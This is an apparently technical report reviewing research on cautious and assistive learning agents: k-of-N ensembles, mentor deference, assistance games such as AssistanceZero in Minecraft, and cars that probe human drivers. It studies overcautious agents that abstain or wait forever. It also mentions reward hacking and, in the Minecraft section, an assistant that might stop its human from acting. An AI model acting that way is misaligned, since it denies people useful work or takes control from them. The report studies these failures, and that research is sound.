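Inverse reward design needs a model of how designers write rewards. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, instead use examples of rewards to train an ensemble of 2,000 neural networks to predict reward. The networks' predictions tend to be similar on familiar inputs and different on unfamiliar ones. The k-of-N method then improves a policy in rounds. In each round, it draws N of the networks, finds the k under which the current policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better under those k.

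The ratio of k to N sets the degree of caution. If 5% of the networks predict a disaster from some action, training a policy that takes the action with 10-of-10, which is the plain average, gives those networks a weight of 5%. Their weight rises to 10% with 5-of-10, 40% with 1-of-10 and 64% with 1-of-20.

In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten name a digit and earn 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, "ask for help", always earns 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters. An agent that trusts a single network chooses help on less than 2% of the clothing. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues optimised the policy for each picture separately, 1-of-20 chose help on 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. Most of the letters on which it did not choose help looked like digits, such as o, s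 and z. When they optimised one policy for all the pictures together, the figures fell to 29% and 6%, because the worst networks were then those that were worst on average, rather than the worst for each picture. The same effect appeared in Lavaland when the planner took one worst case for a whole path.

Part of this caution corrects for overconfident networks. If an agent thought each of the ten labels equally likely to be right for a boot, a guess would have an expected reward of 0.1, so even a risk-neutral agent would prefer the 0.25.

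### More data, and no help

Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the task with 1%, 10% and 100% of the training digits, and added noise to the rewards so that the agent needed many examples to learn that help was reliable. With 1% of the data, a stricter k-of-N rule did not make the agent more cautious about clothing and letters, because the networks had not learned that help gives a steady reward. With 10%, stricter rules made the agent more cautious, and the effect was stronger than with the full data. The table shows how often the agent chose help on new but ordinary digits, with a separate policy for each picture.

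| Rule | 1% of the data | 10% of the data | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-20 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| 1-of-10 | 4.5% | 6.6% | 1.5% |
| 5-of-10 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 10-of-10 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

The fall between using 10% of the data and using all of it matches the cautious control law, which approaches the certainty-equivalent law as the estimate improves. The low figures at 1% have no counterpart in the valve problem because the controller there knows from the start that u = 0 is harmless, while this agent first has to learn which action is safe.

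In another task, a signal shows whether help is available. Naming digit a earns a + 1 if correct and loses (a + 2)/9 if wrong. A blind guess is therefore worth −0.1 on average whatever the digit, but the possible gain and loss are both much larger for 9 than for 0. Asking for help earns 0.05 when it is available and loses 11/9 when it is not. When shown clothing with help available, the cautious agents asked for it far more often than the others did. When help was unavailable, they never asked for it and had learned to abstain by naming lower digits, which put less at stake.

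The driving task is closest to the cautious control law, because the agent can slow down without stopping. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside a road, but in the test they also appeared on the road. The more cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while the policies without caution drove at full speed almost all the time.

### Help that teaches nothing

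The help action is a form of abstaining, because the agent receives a fixed reward and no answer. The policy also stays fixed after training, so the experiments cannot show whether caution would have prevented later learning.

A small extension shows that it could. Suppose the agent sees its reward after every choice, each kind of clothing has one correct label out of ten, and the same kind comes up 20 times. Choosing help every time gives a total reward of 5 and reveals nothing about the label. Trying the labels in turn until one is correct, then repeating it, gives 15.5 on average. A strict k-of-N agent would choose help on the first picture, learn nothing, and choose help on the other 19, which is turn-off. A risk-neutral agent that considered only the current picture would do the same, since help gives 0.25 and a guess gives 0.1 on average. The agents fail because they leave later pictures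 out of the calculation, and risk aversion makes this failure more likely.

Two papers from 2026 apply similar caution during policy training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards that are all sufficiently correlated with the true one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* weakens learning updates where the reward is likely to be wrong. Both aim to limit the harm from a wrong reward rather than to find the true reward.

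### Handing control to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that has someone to learn from. The agent assigns probabilities to world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. It selects models from the most probable down until their total probability reaches a threshold β, for example 95%. It then follows the plan with the best worst case among those models.

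At each step, the agent may let a mentor, possibly a person, choose the action. To decide, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. If the mentor's value is 0.7, the agent's is 0.4 and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, it defers with probability 15%. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero, which means that any plan it chose might end in ruin.

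Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. Each time the mentor acts, the agent observes the action and its result. The world-models that remain probable come to predict the same results, so the agent's worst-case estimate of value rises towards the true value. Once the agent no longer expects more reward from the mentor than from acting itself, it has no reason to defer. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5 and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

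The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened. For any such event that is simple enough to compute, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

Here w is the prior probability of a world-model that matches the real world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Past observations cannot count against this model, because the event has not yet occurred. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set that the agent considers, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, or even recognise it as a disaster.

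The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.99999999, and β = 0.95 guarantees nothing. The agent's prior must also include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and rewards must never fall below some positive amount. No practical algorithm exists except for very simple sets of models. The results on performance and deferring hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to approach it. The mentor may still cause the event. The agent also observes its reward directly, so it is uncertain about how the world works but not about whether the reward reflects what people want.

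Without the mentor, this agent would be prone to turn-off. Cohen and Hutter introduce the mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. The mentor is like an operator who turns the valve when the controller will not, while the controller watches and learns the gain. The agent is cautious when it acts, but its rule for deferring leads it to explore. This rule is cruder than that of the probing robot in the off-switch game because it does not calculate the value of an answer. Some of the agent's caution is also permanent. If the mentor never goes near the pot of gold, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never go near it either.

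*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies a related idea to the KL penalty used in RLHF. The reference model is a pessimistic imitator of a trusted demonstrator. With high probability, it never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator would, so its probabilities can add up to less than one, and the agent may ask for help instead of choosing an action. The penalty then discourages any action the demonstrator might never take, even if the model is uncertain about this.

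### Pausing before an option disappears

In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) consider an agent with conflicting evidence about what someone wants, as when a person asks for avocado toast but usually eats cake. They want the agent to make progress and to pause only when its next step would rule out something the person may turn out to want.

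The agent calculates, for each reward function it considers possible, how much an action would reduce the best result still achievable, compared with doing nothing. It then subtracts the average of these losses, multiplied by a weight λ, from the action's value. Earlier methods built such a penalty into the reward, which discouraged whole plans. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply the penalty only to the choice of the next action, so the agent can start a plan and stop partway. In their cooking world, flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. If the evidence is split between cake and toast, the agent should make dough and stop.

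The pause is useful only if information arrives during it, and the cooking experiments provide none. Suppose the right dish is worth 1, the agent discounts the future by 2% a step, and λ = 1. With the evidence evenly split, baking the cake scores 0.01 and waiting scores 0.49. Waiting always appears to lose little reward because the agent assumes it can bake on the next step. But the next step offers the same choice with the same scores, so the agent waits forever. It would bake only if it were more than 98% sure that the person wanted cake.

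In one such failure in the experiments, both sources of evidence favoured cake, but one way of combining them gave the agent a belief about cake's value with mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.71. This belief implies a 22% chance that cake is unwanted, and the agent did not bake. Krasheninnikov and colleagues intend the agent to use the pause to get more information about the reward, but they leave tests with active learning to future work.

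### Errors that cannot be undone

Abstaining is easier to defend when a mistake would be permanent. In the earlier examples, having more decisions ahead strengthened the case for learning, but that can fail if one bad trial ends all future reward. Suppose a familiar option gives a reward of 1 a round, and an unfamiliar one has an 80% chance of giving 1.1 a round. If a bad trial loses 10 once and the agent can then return to the familiar option, trying the new one is better on average when more than 25 rounds remain. If a bad trial ends all future reward, trying the new option gives only 0.88 a round on average, so it is a mistake however many rounds remain. The risk would have to be below about 9% to justify the trial.

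Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study the harder case where danger recurs. The agent's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so even a 1% risk per round leaves less than a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 500 rounds. They show that, in general, an agent must either keep consulting a mentor or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable by ordinary standards, both the agent's shortfall against the mentor and its rate of questions go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

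In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone in states close to ones it has already asked about and asks for help in all others. It never observes its reward, so like the robot in Lavaland, it learns nothing about the reward by trying things. Its caution ends through asking, because each question adds to the states where it can act alone.

The risk of irreversible harm is thus a reason not to experiment, and it makes asking more valuable. Doing nothing is not always safer, though. A car that stops on a motorway because it does not recognise the road ahead may cause the accident it was trying to avoid. The pessimistic agent is less exposed to this problem because its mentor acts when the agent will not.

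## An assistant that infers a builder's goal in Minecraft

The robot in Lavaland read its designer's reward function once and then planned alone. Many assistants instead work beside the person they serve, whose actions are evidence of what they want. An assistance game models this arrangement as a human and an AI sharing a goal that only the human knows at the start. The most ambitious test so far is in Minecraft, where an assistant helps build a house without seeing the plan. None of the papers below compares its assistant with the three controllers, so those comparisons are an interpretation, as are the worked numbers without a named source.

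### A reward that only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the world changes, a discount factor γ and a reward function R that depends on hidden parameters θ. At the start, chance picks θ and only the human sees it. Both players then receive the same reward at every step, so the best pair of policies is the one that maximises

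E[ Σ γ^t R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) ]

where a^H is the human's action and a^R the assistant's.

The problem becomes simpler once the designer fixes a rule π_H(a^H | s, θ) for how the human behaves. The human is then part of the environment, and the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), meaning a single-agent problem in which some of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is θ. Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) prove this equivalence in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. After each human action the assistant updates its belief b by Bayes' rule,

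b'(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(a^H | s, θ)

and the value of acting optimally satisfies

V(s, b) = max over a^R of E[ R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) + γV(s', b') ]

This is the same Bellman recursion as for the valve, with a belief about goals in place of a belief about the gain. The last term includes the value of future learning, so no separate bonus is needed. When the players move at the same time, the assistant can influence what it learns only by changing the situation in which the human acts next.

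Unlike a valve, which does not help a controller learn its gain, a person may well help an assistant learn what they want. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the human and a staple 0.49. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips. A robot with no prior knowledge of these values would infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9, although 50 of each would be worth 50. If the human instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot correctly infers that they are nearly indifferent. Doing what would be best alone is therefore not always best in front of a learner. Once a designer has fixed the human's policy, though, the assistant benefits from such teaching only if that policy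 includes it.

### Learning and acting in one policy

Shah and colleagues contrast assistance with reward learning, in which a system learns a reward model from feedback and then plans with it, as in RLHF. They argue for assistance because a single policy can account for how its actions affect what it will learn. In their example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy, but doesn't know which filling they prefer. Every pie needs dough, so the robot can make the dough right away, leave all the fillings unused and ask when the person is free.

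That plan has three features that a separate reward learner would lack. The robot starts work because it expects feedback later, keeps its options open until the feedback arrives, and asks a question whose answer will change what it does. Krasheninnikov and colleagues speculate that methods for choosing questions will have to ensure that the questions are relevant in this way, so that a household robot doesn't ask about the colour of the walls while it is baking a cake. Their own agent could wait forever because its rule for pausing ignored when an answer might come. A POMDP solution takes this timing into account and waits only if the expected answer is worth the delay.

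Control engineers would recognise Shah and colleagues' argument as the case for dual control. It has the same difficulty, since its advantages depend on an exact solution, which can be found only for small problems. Earlier experiments with assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer.

### Building without the plan

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger assistance game. A human and an assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Only the human sees the goal house, which comes from a collection designed by Minecraft players. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. At each step a player can do nothing, move, place a block or break one. Both players receive a reward of 1 when an action brings the structure one block closer to the goal, and −1 when it takes the structure one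 block further away.

An assistant that considered only its next action would place a block if the cell was more likely to need that block than to stay empty. If it put those chances at 40% and 60%, placing the block would be worth −0.2 on average, so it would abstain.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero is given the rules and the score, but an assistant isn't given the human's next action or the correct blocks. AssistanceZero's network therefore adds two outputs, which predict the human's next action and the kind of block that belongs in each cell. It keeps AlphaZero's policy, which suggests promising actions, and its value, which estimates future reward. All four outputs depend on the whole history of play.

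The program chooses each action by running simulations from the current position, 100 of them during training. At each step, a simulation picks an assistant action that has a high estimated value or that the search has rarely tried, samples a human response from the network's predictions, and computes the resulting position. It repeats this until it reaches a position the search has not visited. The value output scores that position, and the program uses the score to update its value estimates for the actions that led there. The policy output learns to imitate the search, the value output learns from the rewards that followed, and the two predictors learn from the human's actual actions and the actual target house.

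The simulated human used in training determines how the assistant interprets each action. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, with an experienced player assisting in half of the sessions. A network trained to imitate these people predicted their actions well but built too slowly. Networks trained to build as efficiently as possible predicted poorly and built too fast. The best compromise, called piKL, uses tree search guided by the imitation network. Assistants trained with the efficient builders did worst overall when paired with other simulated humans.

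### Doing little, for different reasons

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two kinds of alternative. The first used PPO, an algorithm common in RLHF. PPO has no search and doesn't separate predicting from acting. The second followed the way developers train coding assistants. The researchers generated 10,000 building sessions with the imitation network, deleted the goal from the records and trained a "pretrained" assistant to predict the builder's next action. They then fine-tuned a copy of this assistant on the recordings of the expert human assistant. The table groups the results by simulated human because the two groups start from different baselines.

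| Simulated human | Assistant | House built by assistant | Human's place and break actions | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| Imitation | PPO, with memory | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| Imitation | PPO, without memory | 2.2% | 200 | 72.4% |
| Imitation | and rewarded only for its own actions | 3.5% | 200 | 74.0% |
| Imitation | and trained to place correct blocks | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
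| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |
| piKL | None | – | 245 | 90.0% |
| piKL | Pretrained | 2.3% | 240 | 89.8% |
| piKL | Fine-tuned | 2.9% | 241 | 90.4% |
| piKL | AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 92.6% |

The pretrained assistant acts when it predicts the human's next action with high confidence and otherwise does nothing. This apparent caution comes from the way the assistant samples its actions. Laidlaw and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which raises each probability to the power 1/0.3 before rescaling and so favours the most likely option. Suppose the network gives a 30% chance to doing nothing and 5% to each of 14 ways of placing a block. The total chance it gives to placing a block is 70%, but after rescaling the assistant does nothing 97% of the time.

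The assistant is also responding to the wrong uncertainty, because its doubt is about the order of the human's work rather than the goal. If 14 cells of a floor are still empty, it may be confident that all of them need a block and still not know which one the human will fill next. A cautious controller acts more strongly as it learns the gain, but this assistant could hold back even if it knew the goal perfectly.

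PPO's inactivity has another cause. PPO had no trouble building houses when it could see the plan, but Laidlaw and colleagues believe the training signal was too noisy without the plan. The shared reward depends partly on what the human does, and even a sensible guess about the house is often wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the data was that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose reward, so the policy gradually came to do neither.

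This resembles turn-off, because a policy that rarely places blocks produces few examples of good placements to learn from. But this feedback loop runs through training, across thousands of houses, and it keeps the assistant's skill from improving. The controller in the valve problem lacked evidence about the particular system it was controlling, whereas a passive assistant in Minecraft keeps getting evidence about the human's plan from every block the human places.

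The variants of PPO support the noise explanation. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions removes the human's contribution to the noise, and training it directly on correct placements adds a clearer signal. With both changes, the assistant's share of the house rose to 7.2%, the highest share among the 21 variants. Adding an objective for predicting the goal did not increase it, and one variant's assistant did net damage equal to 14.4% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn, however, that an assistant rewarded only for its own work might try to stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself. The comparison with AssistanceZero is not quite even, since the published settings imply about 4.9 million training steps for PPO and 8.2 million for AssistanceZero.

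### Does the search plan to learn?

AssistanceZero learns about the house as it goes. Without the network's memory, its share of the building fell from about 25% to nothing. As with online RLHF, it counts as actively probing only if it also takes future learning into account when it chooses an action.

The answer is in the search's estimate of reward. For a simulated pair of actions that extends the history h to h', the estimate is

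R̂ = Σ over θ of R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) × p(θ | h')

The network computes the belief p(θ | h') from the extended history, which includes the human's simulated action. So if the search simulates the human breaking a block, the rest of that branch uses a belief in which the block was probably wrong. (In Minecraft, the program scores the assistant's own action with the belief from just before the human's reply, which reduces noise without changing the average.) The network's value output also depends on the extended history, and it was trained on sessions in which the assistant used what the human had revealed. The value can therefore be higher when the assistant knows more, even if the blocks are the same.

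This is implicit probing as defined for the valve, because the search approximates the Bellman recursion with belief updates included. The search also favors rarely tried actions, but it does so to explore imagined futures, which gives the assistant no reason to experiment in the world.

The assistant has no action for asking a question, but it can test a guess by placing a block. Suppose the block it gave a 40% chance of being right is one of ten similar blocks that all depend on the same fact. The assistant could place one and see whether the human removes it. If the block is right, the assistant can add the other nine. If it is wrong, removing it recovers the lost point. Ignoring discounting, this experiment adds an average of 4 points, compared with 0 for an assistant that never places any of the ten blocks.

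In practice the experiment is worth much less than 4. The human will get to that row eventually, and their first block will reveal the answer anyway, so the experiment only saves the assistant time. The assistant discounts reward by 5% a step, which means a block placed 60 steps from now counts for less than 5% of a block placed immediately. Since sessions can last 1,500 steps, information that becomes useful only late in the building has almost no effect on the choice.

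Nobody has shown that AssistanceZero ever gives up reward in order to learn. Laidlaw and colleagues did not set out to test this, and their results would look much the same for an assistant that only adapted. One test would be to retrain it with a search that holds its current belief fixed throughout each simulation, and a value estimate that ignores what the human reveals. If the assistant then made fewer speculative placements, the original was probing. Turning off the search only after training would not settle the question. When Laidlaw and colleagues tried that, the assistant did just as well (27.3% of the house), because the policy output already reflected what it had learned from the search.

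### Corrections from real people

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. After a practice round, each person built the same house in all four conditions, and the order of the conditions varied. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The study was small, but the gap between the two AI assistants was well outside the margins of error of 0.3 and 0.4.

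Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. The assistant deferred to the human's judgement without asking a question. It acted on its best guess and the human corrected it afterwards, which works well when a wrong block takes one action to remove.

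Deference of this kind depends on how the assistant interprets the human's actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with blocks in which no action by the human can change the outcome. Two blocks stand one on top of the other, and the human and then the robot will add one each. One possible goal needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that people build as if they were alone. Someone who wants both at the side must place theirs there, while someone with the mixed goal could start with either. If b is the robot's initial probability that both belong at the side, then after the human places a block there it rises to

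2b / (1 + b)

If b starts at 0.2, the probability that the human wants both blocks at the side rises only to one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human had placed a block on top, the robot would have been even more confident of the mixed goal. Whenever b is below one third, a human who wants both blocks at the side cannot get them, even though the robot has applied Bayes' rule correctly to its model of the human.

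Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that expects people to choose informative actions. A person with the mixed goal loses nothing by starting on top, so the robot takes a block placed at the side as a clear signal that both blocks belong there. They prove that a robot can plan as if all uncertainty will vanish after one step and still be optimal, provided that every goal has its own signal and signalling loses no reward. Such a planner is cautious and doesn't need to probe, because the human provides the information.

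The gain depends on people behaving as the robot predicts. Suppose 20% of people want both blocks at the side. The first robot always builds the mixed shape, so it is right 80% of the time. The second is right every time if people signal their goal. If they build as they would alone, half of those who want the mixed shape start at the side, the robot builds the wrong shape for them, and it is right only 60% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the second robot still gives people more control over the result, which is true for anyone who has learned how it responds.

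### When an assistant goes looking

The Minecraft assistant could see the whole grid, so it could learn without taking extra actions to gather information. Information was harder to get in the earlier experiments in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019). Two agents moved around a small grid and collected objects, but only one, the principal, knew which of two kinds to collect. Each object of the right kind added 1 to the reward both agents received, and each of the wrong kind subtracted 1. The agents could not send each other messages. Woodward and colleagues trained them together on this shared reward, with no bonus for gathering information.

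When the assistant could see the whole grid, it watched the principal's movements and then joined in. When each agent could see only the neighbouring cells, the assistant followed the principal until it saw a revealing move, then went off to collect objects by itself. In a third version, there was one object and a small penalty each time the principal moved. The assistant knew which kind of object to collect in half the games, so the principal had reason not to volunteer the answer. When the assistant did not know, it moved into the principal's view, and the principal stepped towards the object only if it was worth collecting. Woodward and colleagues describe this as asking and answering a question.

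This is better evidence of probing than anything from Minecraft, because the assistant used moves to get information and changed its behaviour depending on what there was to learn. It had only a memory and a reward that covered the whole game, with no explicit belief or search. Trial and error can evidently produce an assistant that probes in a game with ten steps and two possible goals, but PPO made almost no progress with 10^400 possible goals.

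Each pair of agents developed habits that were partly specific to that pair. In a fourth experiment, ten people took the principal's place and scored an average of 4.2 with an assistant and 3.8 alone. The assistant misread the person in 12% of games and collected the wrong kind throughout those games. Excluding them, the average with an assistant was 4.7, about the same as for two trained agents.

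*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes questions among the actions an assistant can choose. Its language-model assistant, REVOIR, keeps a few weighted guesses about what the user wants. It simulates the user's answer to a possible question, works out how much better it could then act, and asks only if the improvement exceeds the burden on the user. In a simulated kitchen, with users unlike those in its examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

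REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could also correct an answer after receiving it, and in a test with a smaller model, the combined number of questions and corrections fell. Similarly, the probing robot in the off-switch game had much less reason to ask once it could learn from the results of acting. REVOIR's result also suggests that AssistanceZero might not ask much even if it could, since its users can correct it with so little effort. REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call myopic, so it could miss a question that is useful only because of the next question it makes possible.

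### What learning can guarantee

The assistants in Minecraft and in the object-collecting games learned from simulated partners, with no guarantee of how well they would perform. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee, for a game repeated over T rounds. In each round, the human sees a new preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The algorithms' performance is measured against the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight.

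Finding that pair is hard because there are exponentially many possible policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the search by treating an assistant's policy as a list with one response for each human action. For a given preference, the list is worth as much as the best action-and-response pair on it, since the human can pick that pair. Each extra pair adds less when the list is already good. Problems with such diminishing returns have efficient approximations that reach 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the optimum.

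Their algorithms therefore guarantee 63% of the best possible reward, minus a shortfall that grows at most like T^(3/4) over T rounds. If the human and assistant agree beforehand on a code in which sequences of human actions stand for assistant policies, the shortfall grows at most like √T. Over 10,000 rounds, these bounds are 1,000 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The same work also proves that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction with a shortfall that becomes negligible per round.

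The guarantee requires that the human also follow a prescribed algorithm and that the assistant see the reward after each round. The preferences can change between rounds, but not in response to the players' actions. A builder with one house in mind for 1,500 steps is a different case, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under a single preference as an open problem.

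## Robot cars that probe human drivers

The Minecraft assistant could learn the builder's plan by watching, because the builder kept placing blocks whatever the assistant did. A car that needs to change lanes may learn much less by watching, because a driver who would make room and a driver who is looking at a phone can behave identically until another car moves towards them. Some researchers therefore have the car move towards the other driver to see the reaction, and several of them describe their planners as dual control. Their aim is efficient and safe driving, so the conclusions about deference below are this report's interpretation, and the worked numbers without a named source are also its own.

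### A bonus for information

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, treat a driver's attentiveness as a hidden variable. Their planner has one reward function for an attentive driver, learned from demonstrations in a simulator, and a copy for a distracted driver that gives less weight to avoiding collisions. It assumes that drivers tend to respond to the car in the way that earns them the most reward. This lets it predict how each type would react to a manoeuvre, and it updates its belief b by Bayes' rule when it sees the actual reaction. The car chooses its actions to maximise

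H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ × r_goal

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, r_goal is the ordinary driving reward, including a penalty for near-collisions, and λ is a weight that the designers set by experiment.

Suppose a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the car nudges towards the next lane, an attentive driver brakes 90% of the time and a distracted one 10% of the time, so one nudge removes 0.53 bits on average. If the car stays in its lane, and the two types happen to slow down 55% and 45% of the time, watching the driver removes less than 0.01 bits.

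Sadigh and colleagues tested the car in three situations. On a highway, it nudged into the lane of a driver beside it, or braked in front of a driver behind it. At an intersection, it inched forward. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them. A comparison planner that updated the same belief but had no information bonus mostly kept driving straight or waited.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some runs they paid attention to the road, and in others they played a game on a phone. Averaged over both planners, the car's estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing improved the estimate in both cases. The car also adjusted its behaviour as it learned, and with distracted drivers it returned to its own lane, braked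 less sharply, or backed out of the intersection.

The study shows that probing improves the car's estimate of the driver, but not that it improves the driving, and Sadigh and colleagues say that estimation is not the end goal. As in Klenske and Hennig's tests, the bonus can reward useless information. Suppose merging ahead of an attentive driver gains the car 1, merging ahead of a distracted one loses 10, and staying behind gains 0. If the driver brakes after one nudge, the probability that the driver is attentive rises from 50% to 90%, but merging would still lose 0.1 on average. If there is time for only one nudge, the car will stay behind however the driver responds, so the nudge has no value for its decision, but the bonus still rewards the 0.53 bits of information gained.

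### Probing without a bonus

Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, class this kind of planner as explicit dual control and propose an implicit one. In their highway example, a driver's action is a blend of what a fully distracted driver and a fully focused driver would do:

u_H = θ_D π_D + θ_F π_F

The car has a normal distribution over the weights θ_D and θ_F, and a probability that the driver prefers the left lane. In a second example, at an intersection without signals, the weights describe how cooperative a pedestrian is. The car is also unsure whether the pedestrian expects the best from the car, expects the worst, expects it to respond strategically, or ignores it.

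The planner builds a tree of possible futures, starting with a candidate action and branching on a few sampled driver types and random disturbances. Each branch contains a predicted reaction and the belief the car would hold after seeing it. After a few of these probing steps, the tree stops branching. Each branch continues through several exploitation steps, in which the car acts on what it has learned but the plan includes no further learning. Hu and Fisac illustrate this with two probing steps and four exploitation steps. The planner optimises all the actions in the tree together, carries out the first one and starts again.

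Later actions can differ between branches, so a first action that separates the driver types lets the car choose a better continuation for each type, which is the only reason to probe. In the merging example, nudging has no calculated benefit if the tree has room for only one nudge. With room for two, the tree includes the case where the driver brakes both times, which raises the probability of "attentive" to 99% and makes merging worth 0.87.

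*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) gives a simple example of such a plan. A car on a ramp does not know whether an approaching driver is cautious or aggressive. After 0.8 seconds it speeds up, departing somewhat from its target speed, to prompt a reaction that helps it tell which. The driver yields, and the car merges ahead without braking.

Hu and Fisac point out that an exact solution would have the car probe only as far as probing improved its expected performance. The tree only approximates that behavior. With the 0.2-second steps used in their simulations, two probing steps cover 0.4 seconds of learning. More steps quickly become impractical because, with three samples at each step, the tree grows from nine branches at two steps to 729 at six. Even so, planning one step took 0.48 seconds on average with one human nearby and 4.03 seconds with three,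 too slow for real driving.

They also prove that their policy has the "dual control effect", meaning that the car's actions can change its future uncertainty. This is a weak guarantee, because the same was true of the certainty-equivalent valve controller that learned by accident.

### Results against the other controllers

Hu and Fisac compared their planner with four others, which together cover all three controllers. One probed explicitly, using Sadigh and colleagues' information bonus with a carefully tuned weight. Another planned over a tree of driver types without accounting for learning from observations, which makes it roughly a cautious controller. The third was certainty-equivalent. The fourth, called strategy alignment, inferred how the driver was playing the game and matched its own strategy to that, so it was also close to certainty-equivalent. All of them updated their beliefs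 as they drove.

Each version of each planner ran 100 times with simulated people. The implicit planner had the best trade-off between performance and collisions, and its collision rate stayed below 15% even in its least conservative version. The explicit planner also had a low collision rate but drove less efficiently. In one run, the implicit planner overtook in 6 seconds, while strategy alignment was still stuck behind the other car after 10 seconds because it never learned that the driver would make room. In another, the driver's lane preference changed partway through. All three planners that did not probe crashed, while the implicit planner had approached along the middle of the road, where it could learn the driver's preference and still swerve away.

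These simulated people followed the same kind of game-theoretic model that the planner used to predict them. In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*, Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023) used a different simulator and added a shield, a safety filter that replaces the planned action with an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent. Their planner also accounts for possible shield interventions, because an emergency manoeuvre wastes time. The planner had no collisions in 50 highway and 50 intersection trials. Its cost was 1.30 on the highway and 1.25 at the intersection, compared with 1.61 and 1.67 for the safest version without a shield.

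They then replayed 50 recordings of real drivers from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with a shield on every planner so that none crashed.

| Planner | Closest controller | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit, anticipating the shield | Probing | 1.09 |
| Implicit | Probing | 1.35 |
| Explicit, with information bonus | Probing | 1.57 |
| Tree without learning | Cautious | 1.81 |
| Strategy alignment | Certainty-equivalent | 1.86 |
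| Certainty-equivalent | Certainty-equivalent | 1.89 |

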